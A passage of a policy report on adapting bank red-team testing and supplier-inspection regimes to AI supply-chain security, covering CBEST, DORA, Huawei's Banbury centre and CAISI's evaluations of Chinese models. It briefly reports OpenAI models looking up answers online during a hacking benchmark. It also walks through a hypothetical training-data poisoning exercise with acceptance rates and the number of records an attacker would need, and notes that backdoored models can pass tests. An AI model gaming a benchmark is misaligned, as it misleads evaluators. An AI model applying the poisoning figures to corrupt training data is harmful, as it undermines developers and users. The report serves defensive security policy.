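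A bank that used all the time available for preparation and closure would need 62 to 65 weeks for the whole process, plus the time the supervisor took to check the reports.

### What the British tests found

British regulators publish a yearly account of CBEST's findings. Before the 2023 edition, only the participating firms saw the results, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023).

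The latest edition, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), covers 13 tests. The red teams used 469 tactics successfully, about 36 per test. Many of these exploited ordinary weaknesses. Some firms had not installed security updates. At others, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, or help desks did little to check who was calling. Some firms had not properly separated the systems used to build software from those customers use. Poorly tuned monitoring made attacks harder to notice early. The most common scenarios were a compromised supplier, deception of staff and a malicious insider, all of which an AI developer should worry about too.

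These results show that the tests find weaknesses, but not that banks have become more secure. The Bank of England does not report how many tactics failed, how many flags the red teams reached, or how any firm's results compared with its previous test. It first counted tactics in this way in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 469. The regulators call CBEST "a highly effective regulatory assessment tool", but they run it themselves, and they have also written that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

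The persistence of basic faults doesn't prove the tests are useless either, since the regulators may have tested different firms each year and red teams may have improved as fast as the banks. It would be better to test the same bank twice with similar flags, then compare how soon the blue team noticed the attack and how many leg-ups the red team needed. The reports required under DORA contain this information, but the tests are three years apart, so most banks will not have a second compulsory one before 2028.

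### Testing a shared supplier once

Suppose 12 banks rely on the same cloud provider and each has to include it in a test every three years. If each bank attacked it separately for 12 weeks, and the provider allowed only one test at a time, it would be under attack for 144 of every 156 weeks, and its defenders would soon assume that every intruder was a tester.

If including the supplier in an ordinary test could reasonably be expected to harm its customers outside the financial sector, DORA lets banks hold a pooled test instead. In a pooled test, the supplier hires the red team and one of the banks directs the work. Each bank's control team still assesses the risks to its own bank, and at least one scenario must target the supplier's own systems. The exercise counts as a test for every bank in the pool. The ECB recommends keeping the number of participants down, because each additional participant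 makes coordination harder.

Pooled testing has drawbacks even when the coordination works. The supplier pays the red team that tests it, so someone else has to check that it hasn't hired a weak one. And if the red team misses a weakness, all 12 banks miss it too.

Pooled tests would suit several parts of the AI supply chain. Hospitals and utilities that use the same base model could jointly test its developer, which few of them could afford to do alone. Frontier developers could do the same with a cloud provider or a data-labelling contractor, but they might not agree on who should direct the test. A labelling contractor holds the examples that each developer has paid for to make its model better than its rivals', so the developer in charge could learn a lot about the others' methods. A government agency could direct the test instead. Each developer would then receive only the findings about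 its own data and the contractor's shared systems.

### Who may act as a tester

Under Article 27 of DORA, a tester must either be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct. Testers also need insurance against misconduct and negligence, and an independent report on how they would protect the bank's confidential information.

The technical standards also require an external red team to have a manager with at least five years in this kind of testing and at least two other members with two years each. Between them they must have taken part in five earlier assignments. Large banks under the ECB's direct supervision may use only external red teams. Other firms can get permission to use their own staff, but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

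In Britain, banks hire companies accredited by CREST, an industry body. The Bank of England strongly encourages banks to change companies between tests, and will ask those that don't to explain why. A new red team is more likely to try something different.

All of these rules measure a tester's experience rather than its results. Supervisors could measure results by planting 20 weaknesses in a practice network and counting how many each applicant red team finds. This would be especially useful for AI, where few applicants will have a long record.

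### A marker in a training set

Suppose the frontier developer that makes the electricity company's base model agrees to an exercise. The NSA has learned that a foreign intelligence service is interested in data-labelling contractors like the one the developer uses, and the red team will imitate that service. The developer's head of security leads the control team, whose other members are the developer's training data manager, a lawyer, a board member and the contractor's IT manager. A test manager from the coordinating agency checks that no other agency has a test planned at the developer or the contractor.

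This scenario concerns data; a full exercise would need two more, such as the theft of a dummy file of weights. The red team prepares 12 marked records, each a correct answer to an ordinary question followed by a random code that appears nowhere else. The red team succeeds if the developer's data staff approve a dataset containing at least one of these records for the next training run. The control team has a list of the codes and will delete the records before training begins. A few missed records would almost certainly do no harm.

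| Weeks | Who acts | What they do | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 | Control team and the developer's board, with the agency's approval | Choose the functions, hire the outsiders and get the contractor's consent | Project plan and scope document |
| 27–31 | Intelligence provider, with help from the NSA | Describe the foreign service and propose scenarios | Threat intelligence report |
| 32–34 | Red team | Plan the attack and any leg-ups | Test plan |
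| 35–46 | Red team, with the control team watching | Try to get the marked records approved | Weekly progress reports |
| 47–56 | Red team and blue team | Compare their records and replay the attack | A report from each team |
| 57–58 | Test manager | Check both reports | Notice that they are complete |
| 59–66 | Developer and contractor, then the agency | Plan the repairs and close the test | Summary, repair plan and attestation |

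The rules of engagement tell the red team to stay out of the labellers' personal details and the data of the contractor's other customers, whose permission is a separate legal matter. The head of the control team stops the exercise at once if any of the following happens:

- Somebody proposes pausing a training run because of the red team's activity.
- A marked record is still in the approved dataset two days before training begins.
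- The blue team finds an intruder whom the red team doesn't recognise.
- The red team reaches another customer's data.
- The contractor withdraws its consent.
- The control team cannot reach the leader of the red team within an hour.

The head of the control team can stop the exercise alone but needs the test manager's agreement to start it again.

Suppose the red team spends its first four weeks trying to get into the contractor's systems from outside and fails. The test plan allows for this, so the control team gives the red team an ordinary labeller's account, as if the foreign service had recruited an employee. In week 40 the red team submits the 12 records. The contractor's reviewers reject two and the developer's filters remove another six. In week 44 the data staff approve a dataset containing the remaining four, for a training run due to begin in week 48. The control team uses its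 list to find the four records and deletes them that day. In the replay, the blue team discovers that the account had set off an alarm in week 41. An analyst had dismissed it, thinking a labeller was working late.

The exercise has shown that a single labeller can get data into the training set, but not that an outsider can. The four weeks of failure are modest evidence that the contractor's outer defences work. The exercise also doesn't show whether the data would have changed the model's behaviour, which would have to be checked with seeded tests.

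One-third of the records got through. If harmful records got through at the same rate, an attacker would have to submit about 750 to get 250 accepted, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker might need to submit more, because reviewers might notice a harmful answer more readily than a correct one with a code at the end. The developer could make the attack harder by limiting each account to 50 records in any one dataset. An attacker would then need 15 accounts instead of one.

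### How a developer differs from a bank

Banks accept some risk to live systems because a red team learns more there. That risk is harder to accept for a large training run. A run that uses 20,000 accelerators at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour each costs $960,000 a day. If the blue team found the marked records in the middle of a run, believed they were real poison and paused for three days to investigate, the pause would cost $2.9 million. Going back to a version of the model saved a week earlier would waste another $6.7 million. The exercise above therefore stops just before training.

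With this precaution, the exercise doesn't test whether the developer's staff would stop an expensive run on a suspicion. They could discuss it at the replay, but people are more willing to stop a run when no real money is at stake. A better test might be a short rehearsal run, in which the developer trains a small model on the same machines and the control team lets the marked records through.

A developer might offer the red team a copy of its whole data system instead. That would be safer, but a fresh copy probably wouldn't include the forgotten accounts and overly broad permissions that attackers look for. The red team should work on the real system until the last step before training, and on a copy after that.

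The shortage of testers who understand AI is less serious than it appears, because most of the invented exercise concerned accounts, permissions and alarms, which CBEST's red teams already know how to test. They would need help mainly with designing the marked records and following them through the developer's filters. One or two AI engineers on each red team could provide it, if they didn't work for a rival. A rule that required five previous assignments against AI developers would exclude almost everybody. The European Commission already lets banks hire testers who fall short of the requirements in exceptional circumstances, if the bank takes and documents steps to reduce the extra risk.

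The contractor may be a poor subject for a full test. The ECB intended TIBER-EU for organisations whose technology is reasonably mature. A labelling firm with no security staff has no blue team to test, and a red team would spend months confirming that nobody was monitoring the firm's systems. The developer could learn the same from a questionnaire and spend the money saved on a log-monitoring service for the contractor.

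Three years is also too long to wait between tests. LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after the attack in March 2026, and another attacker breached the new one in October. A developer that changes its data suppliers for every model could have an entirely different supply chain by its second test. A better schedule would be a full exercise every three years and a shorter one, limited to whatever has changed, before each major training run.

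The biggest difference is the supervisor's power. The ECB can order a large bank to undergo a test, approve its scope, reject its testers and make it start again. It also supervises the bank more generally, so the bank has good reason to cooperate. Agencies acting under section 4(c) of the June memorandum have none of these powers over a developer, so a developer could agree to an exercise and still exclude its weakest supplier.

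Contracts could make up part of the difference. Under Article 30 of DORA, a bank's contract with a technology supplier that supports a critical function must require the supplier to take part in the bank's tests. If a European bank relied on a hosted AI model for such a function, the requirement would probably cover the model's developer. But the developer could argue that a contractor who labelled data two years earlier was outside the test. The Pentagon could write a clause into its AI contracts that also covered the developer's suppliers. The manager of any such test should have no say over those contracts or over declaring companies a supply-chain risk, so that the developer has less reason to hide its weaknesses.

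A developer without government contracts would need another reason to volunteer. Banks have one because supervisors in other countries accept the attestation, so the bank doesn't have to repeat the test. If the NSA, the Department of Energy and Britain's agencies agreed to accept one another's exercises, a developer could open its systems for 12 weeks once instead of three times.

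## Inspecting products from suppliers the government does not trust

The exercises described so far treat the developer as a possible victim that wants to find its own weaknesses. Sometimes a government suspects the supplier itself, or a state that could give it orders. The government then has to inspect the product even though the people who know it best may have reasons to hide something. Britain has long experience of this with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

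### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

In November 2010 Huawei, whose equipment was used in several British telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* put the staff at 38. Recruits worked under escort while they waited for clearance, typically for six months. One recruit failed the checks in 2018 and had to leave.

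GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, which was set up in 2014, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. BT, Vodafone and several government departments also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering and found no major concerns.

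The NCSC, the centre and the network operators agreed on a programme each year, aiming to inspect every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre then asked Huawei's headquarters for the source code, due within 30 days, and the hardware, due within 12 weeks. The inspectors read the code in Banbury, partly with tools they had written themselves, and tested products on copies of the operators' networks. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. They reported the weaknesses to the operators, the NCSC and Huawei's own engineers, but few people outside Huawei saw the code.

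Board members had to keep what they learned confidential unless the information's owner agreed to release it. The annual report was an exception, though the board considered Huawei's views on what was commercially sensitive. In 2018 and 2019 the board published its full analysis, with no secret annex. Every member, including Huawei's executives, approved the text, which made it hard for Huawei to dismiss the findings as propaganda.

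### Code that did not match the product

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* assured the government that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* offered only "limited assurance".

Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code, so the inspectors had been looking for flaws in incomplete copies. Huawei delivered everything again by December 2017, ahead of the deadline, and every new package contained more code than the old one.

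A second problem, which was harder to fix, was confirming that the source code the inspectors had read was the code in British networks. A build process turns the source code that programmers write into the program that runs on the equipment, so the inspectors tried to rebuild four products from source. By the 2018 report, Huawei and the centre had succeeded with one. A year later, no operator had been able to install that version because it depended on other software that the operators' networks could not provide. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different programs from the same code. The centre and the NCSC concluded that it would be better to redesign the build process from scratch.

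The code was also poor. The inspectors compared two versions of the software for a mobile base station and found that Huawei had cut the number of full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from 70 to six. But the newer version still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, Huawei's programmers had redefined a safe command to run an unsafe one, so a reviewer checking only that the safe command was used could miss the problem. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The NCSC welcomed the commitment but had seen no credible plan for spending the money.

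The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. This is only modestly reassuring, because a saboteur could easily disguise a deliberate weakness as another mistake in such untidy code. The inspectors could judge the competence of Huawei's engineers much better than anybody's intentions.

### Why Britain removed the equipment

The board had no say over what operators bought. One operator installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to upgrade soon to a version the centre could inspect. It had not upgraded by the time of the 2018 report.

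In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. In July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

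The inspections probably influenced the January limits, since ministers had promised to consider the board's findings. They don't explain the July reversal, because the finding of limited assurance had been public since 2018, and the board repeated it in its sixth report, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. By July, Huawei was going to have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and the NCSC no longer expected to be able to manage the risk. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) came out late partly because of work on the effects of the sanctions. American pressure and opposition from MPs in the governing party also made it harder for ministers to keep Huawei.

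The case still gives some support for inspection. In the NCSC's view, finding so many faults showed that the arrangement was working, and operators learned which weaknesses to guard against while the equipment remained in use. The inspectors also found problems that Huawei had denied. In 2016, for example, Huawei rejected the centre's report on its build process, but the board later confirmed that the problems were real and widespread.

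### Rebuilding a program to check it

The inspectors in Banbury could not confirm that the program in use came from the source code they had read. Software engineers can address this with reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same program. An inspector who has read the code can build the program herself and compare its checksum with that of the copy in use. If the checksums match, the copy in use came from that code.

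Ordinary builds often fail this check for harmless reasons. A tool may write the build date into the program, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Engineers have to remove these differences before a mismatch becomes a useful warning. HCSEC accepted a looser standard, that the two programs be equivalent rather than identical, and Huawei still could not meet it for most products in the trial.

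Comparing the release with a program built independently from the stored source code would probably have exposed the attacks on SolarWinds and XZ Utils, because in both cases the two would not have matched.

A match doesn't show that the source code is safe, as the board pointed out. Someone may also have altered the compiler, the tool that translates source code into a program, so that it inserts the same malicious code into both the supplier's copy and the inspector's. The inspector therefore has to examine the build tools as well.

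### Source code on show

Some suppliers have invited governments to read their code without setting up a centre like HCSEC. Microsoft started its Government Security Program in 2003 to let approved governments inspect the source code of Windows and other products. It announced dedicated "transparency centres" in late 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance, when many foreign customers distrusted the US government.

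The Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky announced a similar scheme in 2017, shortly after the US government ordered its agencies to remove the firm's products. It opened its first centre in Zurich the following year. Visitors could review source code and updates, and check that the code produced the released software. But the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's products in 2024.

The ban made sense even if nobody who reviewed the code in Zurich had found anything wrong. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives updates constantly, so a review of one version soon goes out of date. The Commerce Department was also worried about what the Russian government could order the company to do later, which a code review cannot reveal.

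These visits are also weaker than HCSEC's inspections in practical ways. The supplier decides what to show, and visitors have limited time. HCSEC had permanent staff with their own tools, and even they received incomplete code. Visitors who cannot rebuild the product would have little chance of noticing a missing file.

### Why a training run is hard to repeat

An inspector could in principle check a model the same way, by repeating the training with the same data and code and comparing the weights, but the weights would rarely match. Accelerators add long lists of numbers in pieces, and the order can change from one run to the next. Because computers round off as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total, and these differences grow over many steps. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but the inspector would still need the same kind of machines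 in the same arrangement.

She would also need about $58 million to repeat a 60-day run, at the hypothetical prices used earlier for 20,000 accelerators.

The inspector could repeat only part of the training run. Suppose the run lasts 60 days, the developer saves the weights every day, and she picks three days to repeat from the saved copies. If someone tampered with the run on a single day, she has a 5% chance of picking that day. To have a 95% chance, she would have to repeat 57 days. Unless the developer had fixed the order of the calculations, she would also have to accept small differences between her results and the developer's, which might conceal tampering.

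Even a perfect match would only show that the weights came from the recorded data. If the data contained poisoned documents, the second run would reproduce the backdoor.

The check is much more practical for fine-tuning. The electricity company's software firm might need only an afternoon and one machine to train the base model on old fault reports. If the firm kept the data, settings and starting numbers for any random choices, the electricity company could pay someone else to repeat the training. That would show whether anyone at the firm had swapped the resulting model, but not whether the base model was already compromised.

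### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

HCSEC's inspectors had source code that they could not match to the product. With an open-weight model, a government has the product but very little of what went into it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how American testers downloaded a Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They didn't need the developer's consent or have to wait 30 days for code, and the developer couldn't change the copy they were testing.

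In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks measured ability in fields such as software engineering, and others measured security, including resistance to agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI agent will read, such as an email. In jailbreaking, a user words a harmful request so that the model does not refuse it.

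CAISI has since tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also made a joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, described in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | Tested or published | Capability and cost | Security and answers |
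|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark; one US model cost 35% less for similar performance | Agents 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those using leading US models; complied with 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken, against 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
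| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind leading US models; cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to an OpenAI model from December 2025 | No public hijacking attack succeeded; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Completed a simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts | Helped with offensive hacking without refusing |

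None of these published results comes from a search for backdoors. A hijacking test is the most relevant to the electricity company, because someone could hide an instruction in a fault report and make the assistant misdirect a crew. But it measures how easily an outsider can take control of the model, not whether the supplier tampered with it. A backdoored model could do well on the hijacking test, the refusal tests and the capability benchmarks.

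The censorship results show how a test can miss behaviour that depends on the input. A tester who questioned Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have found much less agreement with Communist Party positions than one who used Chinese. The gap might come from differences in the training text rather than from a hidden trigger, which would be much harder to find.

CAISI could also search for backdoors, since it has the weights. It would first need to run a seeded test of its scanner on models about as large as DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, because Microsoft tried the scanner described earlier only on far smaller ones. The lack of training records is a larger gap, since open weights don't reveal where the data came from, who labelled it or who could change it. CAISI has no arrangement with DeepSeek for access to such records, whereas HCSEC's overseers had some access to Huawei's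 development records. On a visit to Shanghai, NCSC staff chose a software component and had Huawei's engineers look it up in the live development database, which showed that Huawei's products could use outdated and vulnerable versions.

The results also apply only to the files CAISI tested. CAISI warned that the services Z.ai and DeepSeek run might behave differently, and a copy that a company gets through an intermediary might not be the same model. If CAISI published a checksum for each set of weights it tested, a hospital could at least confirm that its copy was identical to the tested one.

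### Measurement or trade policy

Chinese developers have good reason to distrust these evaluations. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and assess the state of international competition. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, introduced the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Press coverage, including the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025), soon repeated the phrase "adversary AI". Lutnick's department promotes American exports and restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in how Chinese models perform.

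Some Americans openly want to use test results to keep Chinese models out. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes a standard that a model from any country could pass, but predicts that no Chinese model would come close. It lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, which is optimistic because detectors often miss them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 also did well enough against public hijacking attacks to cast some doubt on the prediction, although the American closed models resisted CAISI's custom-made attacks for longer.

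The choice of comparison can favour American models too. In the safety tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American developers' extra filters switched on but added none to the Chinese models. CAISI explained that customers would normally receive each model this way. The comparison is fair for a hospital choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own servers, but it is a poor basis for claims about which country trains safer models, because a company can add its own filters to a Chinese model. An American open-weight model would be a better comparison for that purpose.

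The measurements look more even-handed than Lutnick's remarks. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it appeared. CAISI settled on its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5 to 10%. It also reproduced some of each developer's figures to check that it had set the models up properly.

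CAISI has published embarrassing findings about American models as well. In one hacking benchmark, it caught OpenAI's GPT-5 looking up answers online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. It found no such cases for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. Before testing DeepSeek, CAISI had tried its hijacking tests on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On this evidence, politics has affected which models CAISI writes about and how officials present the results more than it has affected the scores. But outsiders can check only some of the scores, because several of the benchmarks are private. This stops developers from training on the answers, but it also stops Chinese researchers from repeating the tests. The British institute's part in testing Kimi K3 makes those results more credible, though Britain is a close American ally. CAISI could also send each developer a draft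 and publish the developer's reply, which would give developers some of the say that Huawei had on the board in Banbury. CAISI's results would be more convincing still if it published equally detailed ones for the American models it tests by agreement with their developers.

### Intelligence on foreign AI

Secret intelligence could reveal some of what inspectors cannot find in a model's weights. In section 4(e) of the June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. The instruction also covers how other countries use and govern AI. It includes data and labelling systems, so agencies could look for signs that a foreign state had tampered with a dataset. Such a discovery would justify a much closer inspection of any model trained on that data.

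The same sentence lists threats to "economic security, and strategic competitiveness" as well as national security. A foreign developer could reasonably conclude that the agencies will target it for being successful, whether or not its models are dangerous. The U.S. government has long maintained that it doesn't steal trade secrets to help American companies. Section 4(e) doesn't change that policy, but the developer cannot check whether the agencies follow it.

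Intelligence works better as a guide to which models CAISI should examine than as public evidence against a supplier. If a US agency announced that a Chinese model was unsafe but kept its reasons secret, a utility in another country would have to take the agency's word for it. If CAISI used the intelligence to find a working trigger in the weights, anyone who had downloaded the model could test the trigger themselves.

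## Access, legal permission and limits during a test

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking anyone because DeepSeek had published the weights. American frontier developers keep the weights of their best models private, so testers see only what the developer agrees to show them. Testers also need legal permission before they attack anything, and one exercise may need it from several companies.

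### Six levels of access

The table lists the kinds of access a company could give, roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Access | Supply-chain questions it can help answer | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the service still behave as it did last month? Does a suspected trigger work? | Small, though heavy use can look like distillation |
| Model with safeguards reduced | What could a thief do with a stolen copy? Do filters hide misbehaviour in the model underneath? | Someone could steal or misuse the unguarded version |
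| Weights | Is this the version the developer approved? Does it show signs of a backdoor? | Theft of the company's most valuable file |
| Training data and logs | Who supplied each dataset, who changed it, and which saved version became the product? | Exposure of personal data, suppliers and training methods |
| Internal networks | Could an intruder alter the data, the weights or a release, and would anyone notice? | Damage to live systems, or exposure of customers' data |
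| Premises and staff | Could someone walk in, or talk an employee into helping? | Distress to employees, and disclosure of matters unrelated to the test |

The electricity company is on the first level. It could send its assistant the same 500 fault reports every month and compare the repair orders, which might reveal that somebody had changed the model. The company could not find out who had changed it, and would probably miss a backdoor.

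Training logs can help trace tampering to a supplier. A log may show that a contractor's account replaced a dataset at 3 a.m., whereas a laboratory can study a model's weights for weeks without learning which supplier could have tampered with them. Reading logs also takes no special knowledge of backdoors. But developers have good reason to guard their logs, because they record which data and settings worked, and that information would be useful to competitors.

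A red team does not have to go through the access levels in order. If it is testing whether an attack on the internal network can reach the weights, the developer shouldn't give it the weights first. More access to a model also doesn't guarantee a better result, as the contest over models hiding their abilities showed.

### What CAISI's agreements cover

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI seem to provide mainly the second level. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed. Some of CAISI's evaluations covered unreleased state-of-the-art models.

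Testers want the safeguards off because, when an ordinary model doesn't write attack code, they cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards are stopping it. In a supply-chain test, running the model without safeguards also shows what a thief would gain by stealing the weights.

But the special copy may differ from the one customers use. If the developer only switched off separate filters, the weights are the same, and a checksum would confirm this. If the developer retrained the model to stop refusing, the weights have changed, and the retraining might have weakened a backdoor. A clean result would then be weak evidence about the version a hospital buys. CAISI could ask for both copies and a record of what the developer changed.

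The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service has planted a behaviour in a model, and learns the phrase that triggers it. If testers typed the phrase into the developer's ordinary service, it would appear in the developer's logs, where an employee working for the foreign service might see it. Testers could try the phrase on a classified machine without alerting the foreign service.

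NIST's announcement does not mention training records, suppliers or attacks on a developer's network, so CAISI has probably learned little from the evaluations about who could have tampered with the models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, and that the government has since renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The next version could add a clause on training records.

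CAISI may also find ways to get information from records without reading them. In March it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards reported. For example, a tester might send the developer a program that counts how many documents one contractor changed after a certain date, and receive only the count. The tester would still have to trust that the developer had run the program on the real dataset.

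The voluntary 30-day framework covers only highly capable models, but the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta. The agency already gets some access as a customer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model. In May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials were finalising a classified contract to continue this use, with a clause to keep the model away from Americans' data, and that the White House wanted the contract to serve as a template for other companies. A customer with a classified contract can learn a lot about how a model behaves, but little about where it came from unless the contract provides for that.

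### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI promised something similar.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The team can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants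 s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, without revealing what was cut. By contrast, Senator Budd's office cited reports in June that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

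Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, though he would still rather have them there than not. He is probably right about the workload. The arrangement also differs from bank supervision because Anthropic chose its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

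METR's task is also different from a red team's. Its staff can read an incident report or find out from an engineer who approved a dataset, but their access to a company's tools does not include permission to break into its build system. A staff member could still help in a supply-chain exercise, for example by joining the control team and later publishing whether the company had told the truth about the test.

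### Whose permission counts

Most of what a red team does would be a crime without permission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed the access they have, to obtain information. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more specific about who can give permission, treating access as unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from somebody who is.

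A developer that rents machines from a cloud provider controls its own account and data, so it can invite a red team to attack those. It does not control the provider's administrator accounts or the software that separates customers' systems and data. Large providers generally let customers test what they rent but forbid attacks on the shared systems. Similarly, if a labeller works from home on her own laptop, the red team in the exercise with the marked records would need her consent as well as the contractor's to access the laptop.

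Testers can be arrested if their permission comes from the wrong party. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its defences, including by getting into buildings at night. The sheriff of Dallas County had two Coalfire employees arrested inside the county courthouse. They were carrying a letter of authorisation from state officials, but the building belonged to the county, and the sheriff did not accept that the state could permit a break-in there. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. An exercise at a cloud provider could go wrong in the same way if only the AI developer had given permission.

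The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The NSA might try to rely on this exemption to test a company without its consent, but getting written consent is safer for everyone involved. The exemption covers only activity that has some other legal basis, and it is even less certain to cover a private firm working for the NSA.

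### Government searches and Hack the Pentagon

When the testers work for the government, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution also applies. It protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches, and it can also restrict private testers acting on the government's behalf. Voluntary consent makes a search lawful, but only within the limits of that consent. For example, a developer's permission for a red team to access its training systems does not cover its personnel files.

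Officials usually need a warrant or something like one to search a business without its consent. The Supreme Court applied this rule even to routine workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). It makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but refused to include hotels in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). AI development is far less regulated and would probably not qualify today, so a law that let the NSA attack developers' systems without notice would face a serious legal challenge. Congress could reduce the problem by having developers hire the testers themselves, as EU banks do.

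A red team may also find evidence of an unrelated crime, such as tax fraud. The agreement should state whether an agency could pass this evidence to prosecutors. Otherwise, the developer's lawyers will advise keeping the red team away from email.

The Pentagon has already dealt with the opposite problem, in which outsiders want to test the government. In 2016, through its Hack the Pentagon programme, it invited people to look for flaws in a few of its public websites and paid them for what they found. More than 1,400 people registered, and they reported 138 valid flaws in under a month. Later that year the Pentagon published a standing policy for its public websites, in which it promised not to pursue researchers who followed its rules, a promise known as a safe harbour. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for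 good-faith security research.

A safe harbour suits a developer's public services, where a stranger can do little harm. Like any other consent, it covers only the systems of the organisation that gives it. The Pentagon could make promises only about its own websites, and a developer's safe harbour could not protect a researcher who followed a flaw into the cloud provider's systems. A safe harbour also makes little sense for the deeper levels of access, because no company would give 1,400 strangers access to its training data.

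### Consent, contracts and regulation

Consent is the quickest way to get access, and the agencies have it now. But the company sets the limits and can withdraw.

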